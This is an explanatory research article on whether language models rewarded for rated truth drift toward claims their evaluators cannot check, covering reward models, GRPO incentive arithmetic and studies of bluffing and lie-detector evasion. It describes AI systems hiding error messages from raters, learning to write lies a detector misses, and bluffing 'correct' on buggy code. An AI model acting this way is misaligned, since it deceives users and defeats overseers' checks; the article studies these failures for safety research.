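# Drift toward uncheckable claims in language models rewarded for rated truth

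## What a truth rating measures and which claims escape it

A large language model is a program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large collection of documents, then train it further to answer questions usefully. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, something scores it, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A truth rating is a score that depends on a judgement of whether the answer is true. The evaluator is the person, learned model or program that makes this judgement.

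Every evaluator faces some claims that it cannot settle with the knowledge, tools and time it has. These claims are uncheckable for that evaluator. If a false claim lowers the model's reward only when the evaluator catches it, training might push the model toward claims the evaluator cannot check, such as obscure facts or predictions. Drift is a rise during training in the share of a model's claims, or of its errors, that the evaluator cannot check. It is a plausible result of this kind of training, but there is little direct evidence of it in open-ended text.

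### From a judgement to a training signal

*Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards of truthfulness for AI systems, describes the training loop. The model receives a prompt and writes some text, sometimes trying alternatives to what currently seems best to find out which get higher rewards. The text receives a reward, fine-tuning makes texts with higher rewards more likely, and the loop repeats. The reward may come from people the developer pays to judge answers, or it may be a click or a sale, in which case nobody has judged whether the text is true. The paper predicts that the trained system will produce some falsehoods if people do not reliably penalise them.

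*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for the last step. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In its simplest version, answer *i* of *N* has the advantage *A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₙ)/*N*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

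The training algorithm receives a number that can reflect only what the evaluator was able to observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what affects what. In the paper's running example, a model answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the report, but nobody has measured sunshine, so no arrow can run from the actual sunshine to the reward. A truth rating therefore measures whether an evaluator accepts a statement after examining the evidence available to it. Accepted statements are often true, but a model that reports its own beliefs can earn the same reward throughout training as one that writes whatever humans would rate as true.

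Evaluators are mainly human raters, reward models or automated fact-checkers. The questions human raters answer may differ considerably between projects. Dunn reviewed what raters judged for early systems in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, a student project at the University of Chicago. Raters for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, using criteria that Dunn found generally ambiguous. Raters for GopherCite, a system that supported its answers with quotations, judged whether an answer was plausible and whether its source supported it.

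Dunn then tried to design a stricter procedure and to defeat it. The strictest version required several reputable sources plus another that the evaluator had found independently. The claim that scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition still passed, with apparent support from an encyclopedia entry, a news article and books by academics. Dunn wrote the claim to fool the procedure, so one success doesn't show how often raters make such mistakes, but it does show that a false claim can escape even when the evaluator thinks it has settled the matter. Both mistakes like this and uncheckable claims lower the detection rate, the share of false claims that an evaluator recognises as false.

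Human checking is slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning needs scores for a great many answers, so developers usually train a reward model on human ratings to predict the rating of a new answer. The standard recipe, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert calls this signal at best a proxy. Preferences also cover tone and format, so truth is only one part of the score. A reward model given only the question and the answer cannot look anything up. It predicts what raters would say about similar answers, so it reproduces their errors and oversights as well as their knowledge.

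*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used an automated fact-checker called VeriScore, which splits an answer into single claims, searches the web for evidence and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports each claim. The original program took about two minutes per answer, but the paper's faster version took less than five seconds, which made it practical as a source of reward. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two forms of reward. One is based on the fraction of claims that the checker finds supported, with additions for detail and relevance. The other gives the whole answer a single binary score.

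None of this is as exact as the checking possible in parts of mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a result with the known answer or run the code. Chen and colleagues say that no consistent and precise method exists for verifying long, open-ended answers.

### Claims about a little-known composer

Suppose that a user asks a model about Ilse Varnhorn, an invented composer on whom reference works have little to say. The model answers:

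> Ilse Varnhorn came from Bremen. Her second string quartet had its premiere in Riga in March 1909. Her music influenced many later composers. The slow movement of the quartet contains a canon by inversion between viola and cello. Orchestras will perform her symphonies regularly by 2040. I compared three accounts of her life before writing this answer.

The rater has a search engine and ten minutes. She finds a short encyclopedia entry that confirms the claim about Bremen. She may be unable to check the other five claims, for different reasons.

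The premiere is a long-tail fact, one about a subject that few sources mention and few people know. She searches and finds nothing on it, so the claim is unsupported, meaning that she has found no adequate evidence for it. It would be refuted only if she found evidence against it, such as a concert programme that puts the premiere in another city.

The sentence about later composers is a vague generality. It is hard to say what would show it false, because nobody has fixed how many composers count as "many" or what counts as influence. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) lists vagueness among the reasons truth is hard to adjudicate, along with ambiguity, subjectivity and a lack of consensus on the facts. Evaluators can still prepare for vague answers. The human evaluators of *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had a separate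 label for them. The answer "Voodoo dolls have many uses" has that label and a score of 0.2, below the 0.5 needed to count as truthful.

Nobody can check the prediction before 2040, but an evaluator may still be able to judge whether it is reasonable. *Truthful AI* gives the example of a weather forecast for a particular day next year, which evaluators can compare with the usual weather in that area. A rater who knew how often orchestras return to forgotten composers could judge the prediction about Varnhorn in a similar way, though she would be rating the claim's confidence rather than its outcome.

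Checking a claim about the canon requires expertise. The score may be free to download, but a rater who cannot read it still cannot check the claim. Friedl and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a drone that streams its laser measurements to a human operator, who receives exactly the data the drone has but cannot interpret it. The problem may be worse in science or engineering, since humans would struggle to evaluate statements they could not have produced themselves, as *Truthful AI* points out.

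The last sentence concerns information that only the model has. The rater sees the same words whether or not the comparison took place. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that when people see only part of what a system did, training on their feedback must, under certain conditions, produce a system that makes its performance look better than it was, goes to excessive lengths to make a good impression, or does both.

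A different evaluator would fail on different claims. The table imagines two others beside the rater.

| Claim | Rater with a search engine and ten minutes | Musicologist with the score and the Riga archives | Engineer with the model's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiere in Riga, March 1909 | Cannot settle | Can settle, if a programme survives | Cannot settle |
| Influence on many later composers | Cannot settle | Can settle only a sharper version | Cannot settle |
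| Canon between viola and cello | Cannot settle | Can settle | Cannot settle |
| Regular performances by 2040 | Cannot settle | Cannot settle yet | Cannot settle yet |
| Comparison of three accounts | Cannot settle | Cannot settle | Can settle, if the logs record it |

So whether a claim is uncheckable depends on the evaluator as well as the claim, and an uncheckable claim can be true. Friedl and colleagues, who call a fact latent when the party asking about it cannot observe it, give the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody could confirm the inference by observation until September 1846, when Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope about one degree from the calculated position. An evaluator in early September would have had to penalise the astronomers' claim or take it on trust, and penalising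 it would have discouraged a correct and valuable inference. A model that makes more uncheckable claims after training may likewise have become better informed about obscure subjects, so the concern is with uncheckable claims that are false.

### Substitution, residual errors and ordinary hallucination

Errors can become harder to detect on average in two ways. The first is substitution, in which the model replaces checkable claims with uncheckable ones. The second involves residual errors, which are those left after training. If training corrects mainly the errors that the evaluator can detect, most residual errors will be ones it can't detect, even if the model makes no more uncheckable claims than before.

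To illustrate the difference, suppose a model makes 100 claims in answer to a fixed set of questions, and an evaluator catches every false claim it can check and no others.

| | Before training | After training, residual errors only | After training, with substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims (false) | 60 (20) | 60 (4) | 30 (4) |
| Uncheckable claims (false) | 40 (12) | 40 (12) | 70 (21) |
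| All false claims | 32 | 16 | 25 |
| False claims that the evaluator catches | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 63% | 25% | 16% |

In both cases the evaluator catches four false claims after training, down from 20, so the two models appear to have improved equally. But the residual-errors model has halved its false claims, from 32 to 16, while the substitution model has only reduced them to 25. The detection rate falls steeply in both cases, so a falling detection rate cannot establish substitution. Residual errors still count as drift, because the uncheckable share of all errors has doubled from 37.5% to 75%. But that model's readers are better off than before, and it would be odd to say that the model has learned to evade its evaluator.

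The share of uncheckable claims can also mislead because it can rise without substitution. If the original model dropped 30 of its checkable claims and added nothing, the share would rise from 40% to 57%. Substitution requires the number of uncheckable claims to rise as well.

Ordinary hallucination, in which a model states falsehoods fluently, needs no pressure from ratings. *Truthful AI* reports that GPT-3, which had learned to imitate human text, was asked from Oxford where the nearest supermarket was and placed it on the corner of Main Street and Elm Street. The answer is specific and plausible, and a rater who did not know where the question came from could hardly check it, but imitation is enough to explain it. Imitation also does little to teach a model to say "I don't know" at the right moments, because the people who wrote the training text were ignorant of different things than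 the model is.

A rise in hallucination after reinforcement learning does not prove drift either. Chen and colleagues measured hallucination in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Across six sets of questions, their hallucination rates were on average 10 and 13 percentage points higher than those of comparable models without such training. The researchers hypothesize that the rates were higher because the training concentrated on mathematics and code and neglected factual accuracy.

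### What would demonstrate drift

The most basic test would be to give the model the same questions before and after training, sort its claims by type, and count how many the training evaluator could have settled. The sorters should record whether each claim answers the question, and they should not know which version of the model wrote it. *TruthfulQA* took the same precaution of hiding the model's identity from its evaluators. Relevance matters because of what happened in early experiments by Chen and colleagues, where a model rewarded through an automated fact-checker answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney, saying that details of his work were not readily available, and adding many correct facts about immigration law. Training pressure can evidently change which claims a model makes. Here, however, the model moved toward less relevant claims that the checker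 could confirm, which is the reverse of drift toward uncheckable claims.

Counting claims does not reveal which of them are false. To find that out, experimenters need a task where they know the truth and the evaluator does not. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses short Python programs, half of which contain a planted bug, and the model must say whether each program is correct. The reward for answering "correct" involves no test of the program, but the researchers know where the bugs are and measure how often the model reports them before and during training. They can therefore see honesty rise or fall even when the reward does not reflect it.

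A change during training might still have another cause, such as a general tendency toward longer answers. A comparison run can test for this by using the same starting model, prompts and amount of training, but a better-informed evaluator. The gap in the weaker evaluator's knowledge is the likely cause if uncheckable claims increase only under that evaluator, but probably not if they increase under both.

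Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built an environment well suited to such a comparison. Their models explain decisions under authorization policies, the rules that determine who may do what in a computer system. There are 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to list every minimal set of reasons that suffices for each decision and so score any explanation exactly. The researchers weakened this verifier in seven ways, for example by giving it an out-of-date policy. They trained models against each weakened version while scoring every answer with the exact verifier, and also did a matched run in which the exact verifier supplied the reward.

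Even that run would not guarantee an honest model. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can do so, even if all the feedback is correct. But the comparison only requires two runs that differ solely in what the evaluator could find out, so neither model has to be honest.

Open-ended text is harder because nobody can list every true statement about a composer, but researchers could still withhold documents. One evaluator would check answers about Varnhorn against only the encyclopedia entry, and another would also have the concert programmes and letters. If substitution occurred, the run with the encyclopedia alone would produce more and more claims about premieres and letters, and fewer claims that the entry covers. Researchers could then use the withheld papers to find how many of the new claims were false.

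## When the reward favours a claim that cannot be checked

Whether a truth rating pushes a model toward uncheckable claims depends mostly on what the evaluator does when it cannot settle a claim. The following calculation illustrates this with hypothetical numbers, not experimental data.

### A familiar claim and an obscure one

Suppose a model can include either a familiar claim or an obscure one in its answer. The reward is 1 if the evaluator accepts the claim and −1 if the evaluator catches an error. The evaluator never rejects a true claim. Familiar claims are true 80% of the time, and the evaluator catches 90% of the false ones. Obscure claims are true 50% of the time, and the evaluator catches 10% of the false ones.

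Out of 100 familiar claims, 20 are false and the evaluator catches 18 of those. It accepts the remaining 82 claims, so the average reward is (82 − 18)/100 = 0.64. Out of 100 obscure claims, 50 are false, but the evaluator catches only five and accepts 95 claims, for an average reward of 0.90. The model earns more reward for obscure claims even though they are false more than twice as often.

In general, if a claim is true with probability *p* and the evaluator catches errors of its kind at rate *d*, the expected reward is 1 − 2(1 − *p*)*d*. Accuracy affects the reward only through (1 − *p*)*d*, the chance that the claim is false and the evaluator catches it. That chance is 18% for the familiar claim and 5% for the obscure one. The evaluator would have to catch 36% of obscure errors, rather than 10%, to make the two rewards equal. At 10%, obscure claims would have a higher expected reward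 than familiar ones even if all the obscure claims were false (0.80 against 0.64).

A harsher penalty strengthens the incentive to make uncheckable claims. If the penalty for a caught error were 3 instead of 1, the expected reward would be 0.28 for the familiar claim and 0.80 for the uncheckable one, and the gap would double from 0.26 to 0.52. The penalty falls mainly on familiar claims because the evaluator can catch their errors.

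This incentive applies only when the two claims compete. If half of the answers that GRPO samples for a prompt contain the familiar claim and half the obscure one, the group's average reward is 0.77, so the obscure claim has an average advantage of 0.13 and the familiar claim one of −0.13. A model could use either claim when asked to describe the life of Ilse Varnhorn, but not when asked where she was born. In that case, a wrong answer competes with a right one, a vague one or "I don't know", and "I don't know" earns more reward only if the penalty for errors is large enough. Training also can't reinforce obscure claims if the model never writes them. Even when a higher expected reward is available, training may not reach it. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a threshold for when GRPO teaches a model to bluff, but nobody has yet tested it on open-ended tasks.

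### Three ways to score an unsettled claim

The calculation above assumes that the evaluator accepts every false claim it fails to catch, but an evaluator could treat claims it can't settle differently. To compare the options, suppose that it settles 90% of familiar claims and 10% of obscure ones, whether they are true or false, and that it is always right when it does. An unsettled claim gets a reward of *u*. If *s* is the share of claims that the evaluator settles, the expected reward is *s*(2*p* − 1) + (1 − *s*)*u*, which is 0.54 + 0.1*u* for familiar claims and 0.9*u* for obscure ones.

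| Treatment of an unsettled claim | Familiar claim | Obscure claim | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept it as true (*u* = 1) | 0.64 | 0.90 | Obscure |
| Leave it out of the score (*u* = 0) | 0.54 | 0.00 | Familiar |
| Count it as unsupported (*u* = −1) | 0.44 | −0.90 | Familiar |

With the same knowledge and evaluator, the same model has an incentive to drift toward uncheckable claims in one row and away from them in the other two. The incentive reverses at *u* = 0.675. An evaluator that rejected about one in six unsettled claims on suspicion and accepted the rest would be enough to remove the advantage of obscure claims.

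A human rater who approves an answer when she finds no mistakes treats unsettled claims as true. But automated fact-checkers that reward the share of supported claims treat such claims as false, since a claim without evidence lowers the share as much as a refuted one.

The effect of leaving out unsettled claims depends on how the evaluator combines the scores. If it adds them up, replacing half of the familiar claims in an answer with obscure ones halves the reward. If it averages over only the claims it settled, the same replacement lowers the average only from 0.60 to 0.54, a weak deterrent, because most of the obscure claims are left out of the average. On hard questions, the reward can even favour claims that cannot be settled. If the model's best checkable answer is right only 40% of the time, its expected reward is −0.18, so the model does better with a sentence too vague for anyone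 to settle, which earns zero.

Counting unsettled claims as unsupported gives the strongest protection against drift, but it penalises true claims that are unsettled just as it penalises false ones. In the example, 45 of every 100 obscure claims are true but unsettled. A model trained this way would learn to avoid obscure subjects, including those it knows well.

None of the three rules gives the model much reason to be accurate about obscure subjects. A true obscure claim has an expected reward only 0.2 higher than a false one, compared with 1.8 for familiar claims. This 0.2 difference is the same in every row of the table because unsettled claims earn the same reward whether they are true or false. The scoring rule can therefore change which subjects the model writes about, but only better checking increases the reward for getting the obscure ones right.

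### A comparison with wages

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a similar problem in the design of pay. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. The worker puts more effort into a task until the extra bonus no longer makes up for the extra effort.

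Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a teacher whose pay depends on test scores in basic skills. Nobody can measure how well she teaches higher-order thinking. If the two kinds of teaching compete for her time, a larger bonus for test scores takes effort away from teaching higher-order thinking. In their second example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. They prove that the best linear contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk, because any bonus would draw all of the contractor's effort into finishing on time. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

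The teacher and the contractor resemble a model whose evaluator leaves unsettled claims out of the score. Effort moves toward the measured task, which for the model means making checkable claims, the opposite of drift. Piece rates more closely resemble the case where the evaluator accepts unsettled claims. If a factory pays for each item and cannot judge quality, workers may produce more items of lower quality. Likewise, if a model is rewarded for each accepted claim, it gets the reward for a claim the evaluator can't check whether or not the claim is true. The economic model therefore doesn't predict the same direction of drift for all truth ratings.

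The fixed wage has no useful equivalent in GRPO. If every answer to a prompt had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. A developer could come closest by dropping truth from the reward, training on other qualities and hoping that the model stays as accurate as it was. But the contractor example suggests that rewarding other qualities might make the model less accurate.

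### Raters who see part of what a system did

Lang and colleagues analyse raters with a limited view in more general terms. In their setting a system acts in some environment, which passes through a sequence of states *s*. The sequence has a true value *G*(*s*) to the rater, but she sees only an observation of it, such as a log file. She forms a belief about which sequences could have produced that observation and judges the system by their average value under her belief, *G*ₒ(*s*). Two quantities measure her mistakes:

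- the overestimation error, max(0, *G*ₒ(*s*) − *G*(*s*)), is how much better the sequence looks to her than it was
- the underestimation error, max(0, *G*(*s*) − *G*ₒ(*s*)), is how much worse it looks.

A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, has an average true value *J* and an average apparent value *J*ₒ. One policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher *J*ₒ. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower *J*, which means that it informs the rater better but does the actual work less well as a result. The paper's example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

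According to the theorem, a policy with the highest apparent value but not the highest true value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy with the highest true value but not the highest apparent value. This follows because apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation. The first policy has more apparent value and less true value than the second, so it must have more overestimation (deceptive inflation), less underestimation (overjustification) or both.

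In one of the paper's small examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 and a working CUDA installation adds 10. A failed installation subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent suppresses the error message (the extra penalty for hiding the error is variable in the paper and set to 1 here). If the log shows that the drivers were installed but contains nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. The table gives each choice's true value, then its apparent value, for two combinations of the chance of success and the rater's suspicion that a log with nothing about CUDA means a hidden failure.

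| Choice after installing the drivers | Success 50%, suspicion 50%: true / apparent | Success 10%, suspicion 90%: true / apparent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 / −2.0 | 1.0 / −4.4 |
| Try CUDA with a normal log | 3.5 / 3.5 | −2.5 / −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 / 4.5 | −3.4 / −2.9 |

When success is as likely as failure, logging normally is best, but hiding errors looks best to the rater. She values a visible failure at −4. She values a silent log at −2, because she thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent stopped rather than hid a failure. Training on her ratings therefore produces an agent that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. Normal logging would look better to her only if she were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

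When the next installation is unlikely to succeed and the rater is very suspicious, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But she distrusts a log that shows nothing after that point, so the agent overjustifies by attempting an installation that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of a simulated rater and found these behaviours in both settings. They also tried a learning algorithm that was given what the rater could see and what she believed. The resulting agent chose correctly in the second setting, which the researchers attributed to luck, but still hid errors in the first, because the rater's choices don't contain enough information to determine the true reward.

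The rater's suspicion in this example has the same role as *u* in the scoring rules. It sets the value of an outcome she can't determine, and too little or too much suspicion can distort the agent's behaviour.

The theorem assumes that each sequence of states always produces the same observation. Applying it to training also assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater whose probability of preferring one sequence rises in a fixed way with its apparent advantage. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is unrealistic, but they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. If the rater knew exactly which policy she was rating and reasoned perfectly about it, true and apparent value would be the same and the problem would disappear.

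Even if these assumptions hold, the theorem does little to predict which claims a language model will choose. It compares a policy with the best possible one, whereas drift is a change from the model's own starting point. A model could exaggerate less after training than before and still show deceptive inflation in the theorem's sense. Overjustification may also work against drift, since a model rewarded for convincing its rater might add details that she can check. The paper also explicitly excludes systems that tell the rater how their actions turned out, a case much closer to a model that asserts facts. The theorem does establish that ratings based on a partial view can favour the wrong behaviour even when the rater is consistent and the data are unlimited.

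### Distrust, dislike of vagueness and the pull of the starting model

The incentive is weaker if raters reject unfamiliar claims, and they may reject false ones more readily than true ones. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports an experiment in which 749 people rated how believable true and false claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. Those given a full briefing rated false claims 2.80 on average, compared with 3.03 for those without one, while average belief in true claims hardly differed between groups. However, for true claims that participants found unfamiliar, the estimates were too imprecise to show that the briefings left belief unchanged. Unfamiliar claims matter most here, so it remains unclear whether a briefing would discourage obscure falsehoods without also discouraging obscure truths.

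Raters can mark vague answers down, as those of *TruthfulQA* did, and a rater who wants a useful answer has further reason to do so. But a reward model trained on ratings may not learn to do the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models, includes a way to test this. A language model rewrites an answer to seem comprehensive by touching on many aspects of the subject, with little detail about any of them. Another instruction asks instead for more depth on the most relevant aspect, at roughly the same length. A reward model that prefers the broad version can't be responding merely to length.

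Developers often also subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The training objective becomes *R* − *β*·*D*, where *R* is the reward, *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the original ones, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then multiplies the original odds of the obscure claim by exp(Δ/*β*), where Δ is the claim's advantage in reward, 0.26 in the illustrative example. If the starting model chose the obscure claim 10% of the time, the best policy would choose it 13% of the time at *β* = 1, 60% at *β* = 0.1 and practically always at *β* = 0.01.

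The penalty had a strong effect in experiments by Cundy and Gleave (2025), reported in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They trained models on the choices of simulated raters who preferred a lie to the truth unless a lie detector caught it. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the models' rate of deception fell toward zero as *β* increased. With *β* below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. These lies contradicted information in the prompt, so they could be checked, unlike a claim about an obscure premiere. Still, the experiment shows that a penalty for moving away from an honest starting model can outweigh a reward for undetected lies.

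*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which rewards models according to evidence retrieved by a search, used much smaller penalties, with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.003. Coefficients from different projects aren't strictly comparable, because their effect depends on the scale of the reward, and real training usually stops before it reaches the best policy. Still, a penalty this small would do little to restrain the model in the illustrative example if training went on long enough. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the penalties that worked for them are practical for the largest models.

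The calculation at the start of this section assumed a fixed detection rate of 10% for obscure claims, but their results show that a model can learn to evade detection. In their experiment an undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so a model that lied at random would score less than by telling the truth once the detector caught more than a third of lies. But the models trained with GRPO lied in most of their answers whenever the detector caught less than about 70%, because they had learned to write lies that this detector missed. Similarly, a model that discovered which obscure claims its evaluator never questions would be caught less than 10% of the time.

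### Whether truthfulness carries over

Perhaps the most hopeful argument against drift is that truthfulness learnt on checkable claims might carry over to uncheckable ones. A model that has learnt to assert what it has good reason to believe could do the same whether or not a claim can be checked. It would have to learn more to be truthful only under scrutiny, because it would need to know what its evaluator can check as well as what is true.

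Correct feedback cannot guarantee an honest model, because a model that predicts the evaluator's verdict, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, can earn the same reward in training. A simulator that learned to judge programs from an engineer's correct labels would differ from an honest model only on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable model becomes an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest model or a simulator.

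A model is "sufficiently capable" here only if it finds the best policy under every possible change in its environment, which no real model does. The second result also assumes that training favours none of the models that meet this condition over the others. Actual training may well favour some, for instance because they are simpler or closer to the starting model, so the theorem doesn't establish how often truthfulness will carry over.

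The two results are consistent with the scoring rules. If raters predictably accept false claims about forgotten composers, the model can learn their mistakes, and the reward works against honesty on that subject. Honesty is more likely to carry over if the evaluator leaves such claims out of training, because then nothing rewards the model for getting them wrong.

Evidence from inside models is mixed on whether truthfulness carries over from one kind of statement to another. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether a statement is true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some of the internal patterns these probes use are shared across many kinds of statement, while others are specific to one. Shared patterns could help truthfulness carry over, but the specific patterns were better at changing the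 models' behaviour. The study also found that training after the initial stage increased the separation between sycophantic lying, which is telling users falsehoods they want to hear, and other forms of truth and falsehood. A model could therefore still represent accurately what is true but become less likely to use that information when a false answer would please the rater.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on mathematics, where a program checks the answer, with training on open-ended conversation, where a reward model scores it. It finds that the gains generalise asymmetrically between the two. This gives reason not to assume that what a model learns from checkable problems will transfer intact, but the evidence is indirect because the study measured general performance rather than truthfulness.

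In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They collected 2,728 examples and separated hallucinations that people readily notice from those they struggle to identify. They then compared a reward for accuracy alone with one that penalised wrong answers more heavily on questions where people were worse at verifying the answer. Across three models, accuracy on questions with hard-to-detect hallucinations was 5.78 to 9.72 percentage points higher with the second reward. The accuracy-only reward had evidently left some avoidable errors where people were least likely to find them.

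This isn't quite a test of carry-over, because the heavier penalty required the researchers to know which answers were wrong. A direct test would train a model only on claims that its evaluator can settle, then check its other claims against facts withheld from the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues hope others will study how honesty generalises from easy questions to hard ones.

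## Experiments in which only one of two answers can be checked

Drift toward uncheckable claims is easiest to test when a model has two possible answers and the evaluator can check only one of them. In Bottman and Oblomkov's code task, the model reads what a function should do and then calls it "buggy" or "correct". A "buggy" answer needs a certificate, which is evidence that a program can confirm. Here the certificate is a counterexample, an input on which the function fails.

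One of the functions should return the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression, *a* + (*n* − 1)*d*. The buggy version has *n* − 2 in place of *n* − 1. For a first term of 1, a step of 2 and *n* = 5, the original returns 9 and the buggy version returns 7, so a program that runs both can confirm the bug. No similar check can confirm that a function is correct, because one that passes many tests may fail the next. For example, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model to judge competition programs, and it found legal inputs that broke two programs with full marks on the official tests, including one input that made a program repeat the same loop 40 billion times.

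Bottman and Oblomkov made each buggy program by changing a working solution in one place, and kept it only if it failed a hidden test. They could also have used these tests to check the answer "correct", but deliberately left them out of the reward so that each buggy program stands in for one whose bug the tests would miss.

The model always receives a reward of *b* for answering "correct". If it answers "buggy" on a buggy program, it receives *r* if its counterexample works and nothing if it doesn't. The success rate *p* is the share of the model's counterexamples on buggy programs that work. On a buggy program, the average reward for attempting a counterexample is therefore *pr*, while the reward for bluffing by answering "correct" is *b*.

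### The payment at which bluffing stops paying

On a buggy program, GRPO therefore favours the attempt when *pr*/*b* is greater than 1 and the bluff when it is less. If *b* = 1 and *p* = 0.77, it favours the attempt only when *r* exceeds 1/0.77, or about 1.30.

Suppose four of the eight answers in a group are bluffs and four are attempts at a counterexample. At *r* = 1.20, an attempt earns 0.924 on average and the group's average is 0.962, so each bluff has an advantage of 0.038. At *r* = 1.40, an attempt earns 1.078 on average and has an advantage of 0.039. These advantages are small, but they push in the same direction at every step.

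If both answers earned the same reward, *pr*/*b* would equal *p*, which is below 1 for any model that sometimes fails. This is the case with an ordinary truth rating, which gives every accepted answer the same score. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) makes the related prediction that training with an unreliable evaluator lowers accuracy if the evaluator accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. With equal rewards, the evaluator in the code task accepts every bluff but only a fraction *p* of the attempts. A higher reward for counterexamples can compensate for this.

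The threshold of 1.30 for the model with *p* = 0.77 depends on the algorithm. Bottman and Oblomkov used the simplest version of GRPO. The standard version also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. They calculate that this would lower the threshold to about 1.00, but they did not train any models that way.

### The pull of the correct programs

So far the comparison covers only buggy programs. On the other half, "correct" is the right answer and "buggy" earns nothing. Training on these programs makes "correct" more likely, and some of this change spills over to the buggy programs because the same network judges both. A fuller condition takes the spillover into account. A training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs when

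*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*, where *κ* = *s*(*W*ₒ*c*)/(*W*ₜ*b*).

The terms have the following meanings:

- *p̃* is the success rate of counterexamples, weighted toward programs on which the model is undecided. If the model answers "buggy" with probability *h*, the program's weight is *h*(1 − *h*), which is 0.25 for an even split and zero if the verdict never varies. A group in which every answer gives the same verdict can't teach the model to prefer one verdict to the other.
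- *W*ₜ and *W*ₒ are the total weights of the buggy programs and the correct ones.
- *c* is how much more the right verdict pays than the wrong one on correct programs. In the code task, *c* = *b*.
- *s* is the coupling. It compares how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one with how far an update on another buggy program would move it. A value of 0 means no spillover, and 1 means that the two kinds of update move the verdict equally far.

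*κ* is the pull of the correct programs toward "correct", relative to the pull of the buggy ones. For one code model with 3 billion parameters, the undecided correct programs had 1.04 times the weight of the undecided buggy ones and the coupling was 0.89, so *κ* was about 0.92. That model would become more honest from the first step only if *p̃r*/*b* exceeded 1.92, which corresponds to a *pr*/*b* of about 2.1.

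Both sides of the condition change during training. The model soon becomes nearly certain about the correct programs, so *W*ₒ shrinks and *κ* falls toward zero. Rewarding only working counterexamples makes the model better at finding them, so *p̃* rises, but only while the model keeps trying. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the spread of bluffing. If bluffs replace the attempts first, the improvement stops and the model keeps bluffing.

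The condition therefore predicts that a run with *pr*/*b* somewhat above 1 will first become less honest and then recover. It cannot predict exactly when the run will recover, because it gives only the direction of a single small step and replaces the coupling between each pair of programs with an average.

### Seven conditions

Besides the code task, Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. "Derivable" corresponds to "correct" in the code task and earns a reward of 0.6 even without a valid proof. "Underivable" needs a certificate, which is a complete list of everything that does follow. A checker could demand proofs for both answers, so rewarding one without proof is artificial. But the puzzles let the researchers generate as many examples as they want and know every answer.

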